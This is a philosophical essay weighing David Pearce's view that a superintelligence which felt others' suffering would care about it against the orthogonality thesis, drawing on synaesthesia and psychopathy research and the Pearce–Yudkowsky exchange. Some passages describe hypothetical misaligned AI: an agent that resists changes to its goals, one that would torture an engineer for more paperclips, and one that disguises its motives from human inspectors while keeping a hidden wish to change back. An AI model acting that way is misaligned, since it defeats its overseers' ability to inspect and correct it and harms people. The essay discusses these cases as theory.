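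An egoist would reply that Jane needn't be confused about anything. She can know that the cow has a mind, and that slaughter is much worse for the cow than missing a burger would be for her, and still care more about herself.

Suppose the burger gives Jane 2 units of pleasure and reduces the animal's welfare by 100 units, and she values each unit of another creature's welfare as much as *w* units of her own. Eating is then worth 2 − 100*w* to her, so she eats if *w* is below 0.02. If she is impartial, *w* is 1 and eating is worth −98 to her, so she orders something else. If *w* is 0.01, eating is worth 1 and she eats, however well she knows how the burger affects her and the animal.

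Still, Pearce is probably right that a better understanding of animal suffering would change what most people do, since most people care a little about animals. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and Jane wrongly believes that the animal loses only 10. She gets 2 − 1 = 1 and eats. When she learns that the true figure is 100, she gets 2 − 10 = −8 and stops. But if *w* is zero, learning the animal's true loss won't change her decision, however large it is. The argument therefore needs impartiality as a further premise, because impartiality doesn't follow from the facts about suffering.

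Pearce's best reply is that Jane doesn't know how much the animal suffers until she has felt it. If she had to undergo its suffering, her own welfare would fall by 100, and even a completely selfish Jane would refuse the burger. Pearce would then no longer need to assume impartiality. However, a selfish Jane would only want to end her own pain, which she could do by ceasing to share the animal's. She might even share it once, remember it accurately and go back to eating burgers.

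Pearce also defends his argument by claiming that the self is an illusion. He calls it an "egocentric delusion" to think that the world centres on one's own existence, and algekalipso adds that a superintelligence would not believe in "Closed Individualism", the ordinary view that each of us is a separate self who lasts through time. If there are no lasting selves, it is hard to say why Jane should care more about her own pain tomorrow than about the cow's. The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick raised a similar question about egoism. He never found an argument that refuted it, and concluded that self-interest and the general good both had a claim to be rational. Doubts about the self also give a mind no reason to care about suffering if its goal was never about itself.

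### From weighing to acting

People often judge that something matters and then do nothing about it. In 2013 Pearce conceded that a greater capacity to take others' perspectives doesn't guarantee matching action. He thought greater empathy made action more likely, but acknowledged that factory farming had continued to grow even as concern for animals increased. He suspected that in vitro meat would change this, which it would do by changing what shops sell, without requiring anyone to understand animals better.

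A superintelligence might not have human weakness of will, but a strong will would only make it better at pursuing the goals it has, which may not include preventing suffering. Psychological hedonism, the theory that all choices aim at pleasure or the avoidance of pain, gives Pearce some support, although he calls the theory "simplistic as it stands". If the theory were true, a mind that shared everyone's pain would have a motive to end that pain, but it would have an equally good motive to stop sharing it.

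Pearce considers a similar worry, that a superintelligence might withdraw from the world and stimulate its own pleasure centres. He answers that selection would favour minds that look outwards and spread through the galaxy. But it could also favour minds that keep their resources over minds that use them to rescue strangers. Pearce himself says that natural selection has favoured egocentrism for hundreds of millions of years.

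### Mirror-touch synaesthesia

Pearce's main human evidence that feeling others' pain leads to caring about it is mirror-touch synaesthesia. He writes that a synaesthete who sees you cut yourself is liable to feel a stab of pain as acute as yours, and that the condition makes deliberate unfriendliness "biologically impossible". He sees the condition as a hint of what a superintelligence could do, and suggests that people might one day engineer a more general version into themselves.

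*Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* (2013) estimates that about 1.6% of people report mirrored touch and about 30% report mirrored pain. If feeling another person's pain made cruelty impossible, nearly a third of people would be incapable of cruelty. Pearce could reply that most of them feel the pain too faintly for it to have that effect.

The original evidence for a link with empathy came from Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward, who tested ten mirror-touch synaesthetes in 2007. Their overall scores on the Empathy Quotient, a standard questionnaire, were no different from a control group's, but they scored higher on the part that measures emotional reactivity, averaging 17.2 against 13.6. *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* (2022) cites further findings in Pearce's favour, including that people with the condition are easily influenced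 by others' emotions and better at detecting subtle facial expressions.

*Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, 2016), a larger study, found no such advantage. It compared 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes with 46 people without synaesthesia and 36 people who see letters or numbers in colour. The mirror-touch group averaged 43.3 out of 80 on the Empathy Quotient and the people without synaesthesia 47.7, a difference small enough to be chance. The mirror-touch group also scored slightly lower than the controls on emotional reactivity, but not significantly. They were no better at reading emotions from faces or eyes, although only about half of them took those tests. They also rated their own social skills lower.

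The researchers also found that 41 of the 135 people who reported mirror-touch, or 30%, said they had an autism diagnosis. That figure may be too high for synaesthetes in general, because the study recruited partly through an autism research website. The study also identified mirror-touch by self-report, so some of the group may not have had it. Still, the best evidence for a link between mirror-touch and empathy comes from one part of one questionnaire, given to ten people, and the larger sample didn't reproduce that result. Neither study tested whether synaesthetes treat anyone better, which is what Pearce's claim is about.

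Some of the synaesthetes in the 2016 study reported feeling touch when they watched videos of someone touching a fan, a lamp or a speaker. These objects feel nothing, so the sensation can't have been knowledge of another's experience. The observer's brain was producing its own sensation of touch in response to the video.

One theory of mirror-touch synaesthesia supports the same conclusion. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* (2024) describes two explanations, which could both be true. Brain regions that process touch may be overactive, or the brain may distinguish self from other in an unusual way. Banissy and Ward (2013), in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia*, suggest that faulty monitoring of this distinction may allow mirroring that other people's brains suppress. On that account,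 the synaesthete's brain partly treats another person's experience as its own, whereas Pearce's argument requires a mind that feels another's pain and knows whose it is.

None of this refutes Pearce's claim about superintelligence. He allows that today's "primitive" synaesthetes have cognitive limits that stop them from acting for the good of all, and his ideal mind would not have those limits. But then the human cases give his claim little support.

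### Psychopathy

Pearce considers sociopaths as a possible counterexample: "Sociopaths know that their victims suffer. They just don't care." He answers that their knowledge is incomplete. A mind can represent suffering more or less fully, and he thinks sociopaths represent it badly, so their indifference is partly an intellectual failure. He believes that everyone has this deficit to some degree, and that by posthuman standards "perhaps we're all ignorant quasi-sociopaths".

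An experiment led by Harma Meffert in 2013 is directly relevant to this answer. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that 18 people with psychopathy and a control group watched film clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. At first they watched the clips as they would a favourite film. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) describes the other conditions, in which participants tried to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, and also experienced the touches themselves. The researchers could then check how far participants' brain activity when seeing pain overlapped with the activity when feeling it.

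The overlap was smaller in participants with psychopathy than in the control group when they simply watched, but similar when they tried to imagine what the other person felt. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports the same pattern in behaviour. People with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when they are explicitly asked to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks where they aren't asked.

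Other results fit Pearce's answer better. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (2024), a review, describes a study by Sun and colleagues of 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 controls. Brain regions involved in sensation and movement responded less to emotional faces and voices in the autistic group than in the controls, and least in the psychopathic group. Brain scans from 2013 suggest that effort doesn't always remove the difference. When participants imagined someone else in pain, those with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy showed weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, which are involved in emotion.

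So Pearce is probably right that psychopathy involves a deficit, but part of that deficit seems to lie in what people do unprompted rather than in what they can do. If Meffert's participants did gain some felt understanding when they tried, then a mind can have that ability and usually leave it unused. Pearce's superintelligence would have to use it all the time. Overlapping brain activity can't settle whether the participants cared more about the person in the clip while they were imagining the pain, and it doesn't even prove that they felt anything like pain.

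Psychopathy therefore shows that predictive understanding of suffering can exist without concern, which Pearce accepts, but not that felt understanding can. His answer is only informative, though, if we can measure how well a person represents suffering separately from whether they care about it. Otherwise he could say that anyone who didn't care hadn't understood. Brain overlap is a rough candidate for such a measure, and Meffert's psychopathic participants did nearly as well on it as anyone else when they tried.

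### Weighing pain against pleasure

Even if every step of the argument succeeded, the resulting mind would still need to decide how to trade pain against pleasure. Pearce says that extreme pain and extreme pleasure both matter intrinsically, so a mind that understood every experience would grasp the value of bliss as well as the badness of agony. Counting everyone's feelings equally, as impartiality requires, would not settle whether any amount of joy in Omelas could make up for the torment of the child in the basement. Classical and negative utilitarians disagree about this.

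Pearce observes that making happy lives even happier lacks "the self-intimating urgency of eradicating suffering". That may be a reason to deal with suffering first, but something can be valuable without being urgent. In the same essay, he suggests that spreading "subjectively hypervaluable states" across the cosmos might be one mark of a full-spectrum superintelligence. A negative utilitarian would see no duty to do this.

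## Whether a mind could understand suffering and not care

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept part of Pearce's argument. Bostrom allows that objective moral facts may exist, and even that anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them. His thesis is only about skill at prediction and planning, so it would still be true if an agent could have all of that skill but lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts. Philosophers might refuse to call such an agent rational, but Bostrom's point is that it could still be powerful enough to change the world.

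The thesis could also be true if the agent did understand. A built-in desire might outweigh the motivation its moral beliefs gave it. Or the agent might work so differently from us that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, so theories about how beliefs motivate people wouldn't apply to it.

Pearce can accept the point about the missing faculty, because he agrees that a digital zombie could pursue any goal. The point about a stronger desire is a bigger problem for him, because a mind could feel everyone's agony and want to end it, but still make paperclips if it wanted that more.

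### Which agents could exist

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong sets aside the dispute about moral facts and asks which agents are possible. He defends a slightly narrower thesis than Bostrom's, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, and he allows similar exceptions.

He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, but suppose we gave it a goal and asked it to design an agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If AIXI would succeed, such an agent is possible. A sceptic can reply that AIXI would fail, so this is not a proof. But the sceptic must then claim that, for some goal, no training, evolutionary pressure or million-year research programme could ever produce a capable agent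 that pursued it.

Armstrong also argues that a human-level AI could have any goal a human has ever had, since someone could in principle make a digital copy of the brain of a person who had it. Human goals range from sainthood to serial killing. More speculatively, he suggests, a programmer could copy the brain of a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and replace "lives saved" with "paperclips made" in the copy.

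His argument about superintelligence relies on an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips could ask an oracle about each of its plans and carry out the best one. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

This argument works well for unfeeling machines but less well against full-spectrum superintelligence. A mind that cared about suffering might lie or refuse to answer if it foresaw what the paperclip-maker would do. Armstrong's argument needs an adviser that gives accurate answers to anyone, and a digital zombie fits that description fairly well. He borrows an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. He doesn't claim to have proved his thesis for every agent people could build,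 only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals.

### The paperclip fetishist

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2013, in the comments beneath the guide to decision theory that crazy88 co-wrote. Pearce had said that seeing why it is irrational to favour a weak preference over a strong one does not require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky replied that Pearce needed something stronger, a stage at which a fact "grabs control of a mind", however that mind is built, and makes it act.

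Pearce responded by asking how anyone could come to value paperclips above everything else. He imagined instilling this value in a person through imprinting, which makes goslings follow the first moving thing they see, through electrodes in the brain's reward and punishment centres, or through indoctrination with a promise of virgins in the afterlife. The person would become a fanatical paperclip fetishist, but paperclips would seem valuable to him only because of their connections to his pleasure and pain centres. Pearce thought the fetish would dissolve once the person learned enough neuroscience to understand this.

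Learning what causes a desire might not end it. Parents who learn which hormones helped them bond with their children don't usually stop loving them. Cutting the connections behind a paperclip fetish would end it, but a fetishist who foresaw this would have a good reason to refuse the operation, since it would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom argues that agents generally have this kind of reason to protect their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later.

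Yudkowsky had a different kind of agent in mind. His agent has a good model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It uses the same criterion to decide whether to modify itself. It feels no pleasure or pain, and it doesn't need to believe that paperclips are objectively valuable.

Suppose this agent wants an engineer's help. It predicts that paying her would lead to 1,200 paperclips and torturing her would lead to 1,000, so it pays her. If the estimate for payment fell to 900, it would torture her. Her agony affects the calculation only if it changes one of those estimates, for instance because people in agony make mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent is possible if anything can accurately calculate how many paperclips each action would lead to, because the output of that calculation could be connected to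 a motor.

### Whether Pearce's reply proves too much

After Yudkowsky's clarification, Pearce said he had taken the paperclipper to be a mind that understood experience from the inside. If an unfeeling paperclipper stumbled on consciousness, he said, it would have made one of the most important discoveries possible about the natural world, and he couldn't see how its goals would stay the same. He argued that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it", and that an intelligent agent should be ready to revise its basic assumptions when it meets surprising evidence.

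Another participant replied, joking but with a serious argument in mind, that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips similarly hasn't understood "the ineffable appeal of paperclipping". Suppose some creature felt that paperclips were wonderful as vividly as we feel that agony is terrible. If fully understanding a feeling means acting on it, a human who fully understood that creature would have to start making paperclips. Pearce's argument would prove too much, because it would commit a full-spectrum mind to every goal that any creature could feel strongly about.

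Pearce's best answer was that no such feeling exists. He had seen no evidence that any experience could make things matter independently of pleasure and pain. "Without hedonic tone, how can anything matter at all?" he asked. He argued that masochists only seem to be an exception. Pain in the right setting triggers the release of the brain's own opioids, and masochists stop enjoying the pain if a drug blocks those opioids.

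This is decent evidence about humans and probably about other vertebrates, which have similar reward systems, but it is much weaker evidence about all possible minds. Pearce expects that there are kinds of experience as foreign to us as echolocation, so it is odd for him to be confident that none of them could matter in its own way. He seemed to feel this difficulty when he tried to imagine one mind with both a pleasure-pain axis and a separate axis of "clippiness", and wrote that he was floundering.

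Someone objected that a mind could understand suffering and still care about clippiness a million times more than about pleasure. Pleasure would then hardly ever affect what it did, and it would strongly favor an act that brought one unit of clippiness and 1,000 units of agony. Pearce doubts that clippiness and pleasure could be separate kinds of value, because he suspects that nature has only one measure of felt value. If he is right, the objection fails, but he offered this as a guess.

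### Whether there is anything left to know

In his fullest reply, Yudkowsky insisted that a paperclipper could understand happiness completely without feeling it. It could analyze the processes in Pearce's brain, predict how much he would want happiness, and explain why he writes papers about how impossible happiness is to describe. Nothing it later learned about happiness would surprise it. Yudkowsky defined knowledge as the ability to narrow down the ways the world might be, so he concluded that there would be "nothing left for it to understand".

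One could define knowledge differently, so that the paperclipper doesn't know happiness until it has felt and wanted it. But Yudkowsky pointed out that by that definition Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximiser either, because he doesn't want to make paperclips.

A participant more sympathetic to Pearce thought the paperclipper's understanding might still be incomplete, because it might know that a certain stimulus produces a certain response without knowing that pain hurts. Yudkowsky's definition of knowledge covers predictive understanding but not this felt understanding. The disagreement hardly matters in practice. If predictive understanding is enough to outmanoeuvre people, a paperclipper that lacks felt understanding is just as dangerous, even though it is ignorant of something important.

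The thread also suggested that a paperclipper might create something that really suffered if it simulated a person in great detail to predict what they would do. Part of the system would then understand pain by feeling it. But unless that part could influence the system's plans, it would no more change the system's behaviour than painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock would change its path when thrown.

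Pearce doesn't believe a digital simulation could suffer, so he needn't worry about this case. But it still shows that he needs a condition he rarely states, which is that whatever feels the pain in a mind must also make the decisions. He may insist on a unified self to guarantee this, but human selves are unified on his account, and people still often act against what they feel.

### Why happiness seems compelling

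Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. When people are happy, their brains represent the state as something to pursue, but they can't see how this representation works. They notice only that happiness seems desirable in itself. If they use empathy to picture another mind understanding happiness, they imagine that mind sharing their motivation, and conclude that any mind that understood happiness would want to pursue it. Yudkowsky said he used to be a "Pearcean" himself and had definitely given up the idea in 2003.

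He still thinks that moral judgements can be true, and that a universe full of happiness is better than one full of paperclips. A paperclipper could agree that the happy universe is morally better, but it would choose the one with more paperclips because that is what it cares about.

Pearce objected that drugs can produce bliss without desire, which is part of the evidence that liking and wanting are separate. Yudkowsky answered that a heroin user who wants nothing during the high will usually want heroin again afterwards. He was less sure about someone who could never desire anything again, but suspected that such a person couldn't be happy either, and that we imagine otherwise because we project our own desires onto them. He offered no test of this view and said he was reaching the limits of what he could be confident about.

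Another participant thought the argument had treated two separate questions as one. The first is whether a mind can have a feeling without the motivation that usually comes with it. The philosopher David Lewis imagined "mad pain", which feels exactly like ordinary pain but has none of its usual causes or effects. Some philosophers would say such a state isn't pain at all. The second question is whether a mind has to feel something to know all the facts about it. Perhaps it could represent another creature's pain accurately without being in pain.

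Pearce's argument requires both that agony always motivates and that nobody can know everything about agony without feeling it. If agony doesn't always motivate, a mind that feels it may still do nothing. If a mind can learn all the facts about agony without feeling it, then never having felt agony isn't a gap in its knowledge, and Pearce loses his reason for saying that a superintelligence couldn't lack that experience. Neither claim is really about ethics, as the participant observed, so deciding whether moral realism is true wouldn't settle them.

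### What Pearce conceded

In a second discussion that year, Pearce proposed treating biological minds, which have a pleasure-pain axis, separately from hypothetical paperclippers. He thought there was a strong case that rational biological minds would eventually phase out suffering wherever they could reach, unless people began to care about fewer beings. A critic objected that this nearly assumed the conclusion.

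Pearce said he still struggled with the idea that a paperclipper could be superintelligent. But if such a mind was feasible and even probable, he wrote, "I agree the Orthogonality thesis is most likely true."

Pearce supported his remaining claim, which concerns minds that can feel, with an argument about heroin. People who try the drug for the first time have many different plans for their lives, but those plans risk giving way to the same one because human reward systems are so alike. Similarly, creatures that learned to rewrite their own reward circuits might all choose gradients of bliss, though he didn't think this was inevitable. The comparison also supports less than he needs, because heroin users share a desire for more heroin, and minds that all sought bliss for themselves might not care about anyone else's.

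The concession matters a great deal to people worried about unfeeling AI. In a later online discussion, one reader granted that full-spectrum superintelligence might well be good by default, but said the main danger was blind "super-optimisation" by a system that felt nothing and had no wish to. A defender of Pearce replied that consciousness had been so useful in evolution that a system without it probably couldn't threaten humanity before people noticed and stopped it. That reply is about how capable unfeeling machines can be, and Pearce has since become very cautious about setting a limit on their abilities.

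The minds Pearce describes may never exist. In the commentary printed with Pearce's chapter, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh questions whether people could rewrite themselves into superintelligences, though he doesn't discuss orthogonality. People would need software that could simulate a whole altered human before anyone tried the alteration, and nobody knows how to make it. Without it, each change would have side effects, and they might spend all their time repairing earlier changes. Nourbakhsh had seen a similar problem in 1980s robotics, where each new layer of behaviour disrupted the layers beneath it. But he was just as sceptical about superintelligent AI, and AI has advanced much further since 2012 than genetic self-improvement has.

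### The moral realist's case

Pearce's argument doesn't cover machines that can't feel. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, makes an argument that would cover them, because it holds that intelligence leads to moral knowledge without feeling. Its author thinks that some things are objectively worth pursuing, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover and pursue them. He puts his credence in orthogonality near 50%, and still gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

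The post's main example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday Indifference", who cares about his future pains and pleasures unless they will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, the operation hurts as much as it would on any other day, and he minds the pain. Most people find his preference irrational. The post argues that a much more intelligent version of him would see that the day of the week makes no difference and give up his preference, and that a superintelligence would likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't.

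Bostrom uses the same example for the opposite purpose. He is willing to grant that the man is irrational but not that he is unintelligent, because the man could be excellent at planning for the six days he cares about. The details of Parfit's story support Bostrom, since the man has no false beliefs. He knows that the operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that "Tuesday" is only a label, so it is hard to see what extra intelligence would correct.

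The post answers that planning is only one part of general reasoning. An AI able to take over the world would have to understand mathematics. Mathematical facts, like moral ones, aren't physical things, so it would be strange if the AI could grasp the first kind but not the second. We wouldn't expect a superintelligence to be a creationist, even though we can imagine a brilliant thinker who is right about everything except evolution. An unfeeling AI might work out that happiness is good without experiencing any. It might even make itself conscious to find out, much as a curious human might try an experience that many aliens had recommended.

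A paperclipper has a reason to learn mathematics, because with bad arithmetic it would make fewer paperclips. It may also have a reason to learn what humans think about ethics. But acting on ethics would reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and so would becoming conscious if there was a risk of caring about what it found. A participant in the 2013 exchange described one exception. If humans were strong enough to destroy the paperclipper and could inspect its motives, it might make itself more like them to survive. It might also leave itself a hidden desire to change back.

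A reply beneath the post gave a more general reason for doubt. Procedural rationality means weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, while substantive rationality means caring about what is really worth caring about. The commenter compared possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each perfectly coherent. Reasoning moves a thinker towards the nearest centre, but nothing marks out the true one, and a thinker that started in a strange enough place might never reach it. The post's author answered that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as tidy up existing beliefs. The analogy with mathematics gives him some support, but false mathematics tends to lead to contradictions, and a consistent preference for paperclips doesn't.

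He also miscalculates the probability of moral realism. He gives it an 85% chance of being true. If it is false, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. He multiplies 15% by 50% to get 7.5% and concludes that realism has a 92.5% chance of being true. The chance is still 85%, because the added 7.5% is the chance that realism is false and human extinction wouldn't matter, which has no bearing on whether an AI would cause it.

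The post quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who states the underlying intuition better. The paperclipper is supposed to master human moral philosophy in order to deceive us, but never use it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial," he writes. Aaronson adds that most Nazis with PhDs were second-rate scholars. Armstrong lists scientists as counterexamples, including the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. These human examples are little evidence about minds that didn't evolve among humans.

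A superintelligence that discovered the moral truth might still kill us. The post's author accepts that if killing everyone were objectively good, the AI would do it, and he thinks we ought to let it in that case.

### From possible goals to likely ones

Even if orthogonality is true, the danger it allows may be very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore bases much of its argument on how companies make AI. Developers train these systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to have goals nobody intended.

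The Effective Altruism Forum post draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If nobody can write a fixed desire for paperclips into an AI, then perhaps no such desire will get in the way when it works out what is good. But difficulty in choosing an AI's goals is no reason to expect good ones. Armstrong made this point against the view that superintelligences will all converge on a few goals whatever their designers intend. He asked why we should expect the results to be more alike, rather than more varied, if designers miss their target.

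Researchers who take the danger seriously also disagree about how certain orthogonality is. Yudkowsky once said he was 99% confident in a strong version of it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought that was much too high, even for a weaker version in which the paperclip maximiser needed to be only half as efficient as other agents. He would have accepted "very likely" for the weaker version. But he didn't think it would be good news if the thesis failed. If some goals are incompatible with great intelligence, he thought human values were a much more likely example than paperclips.
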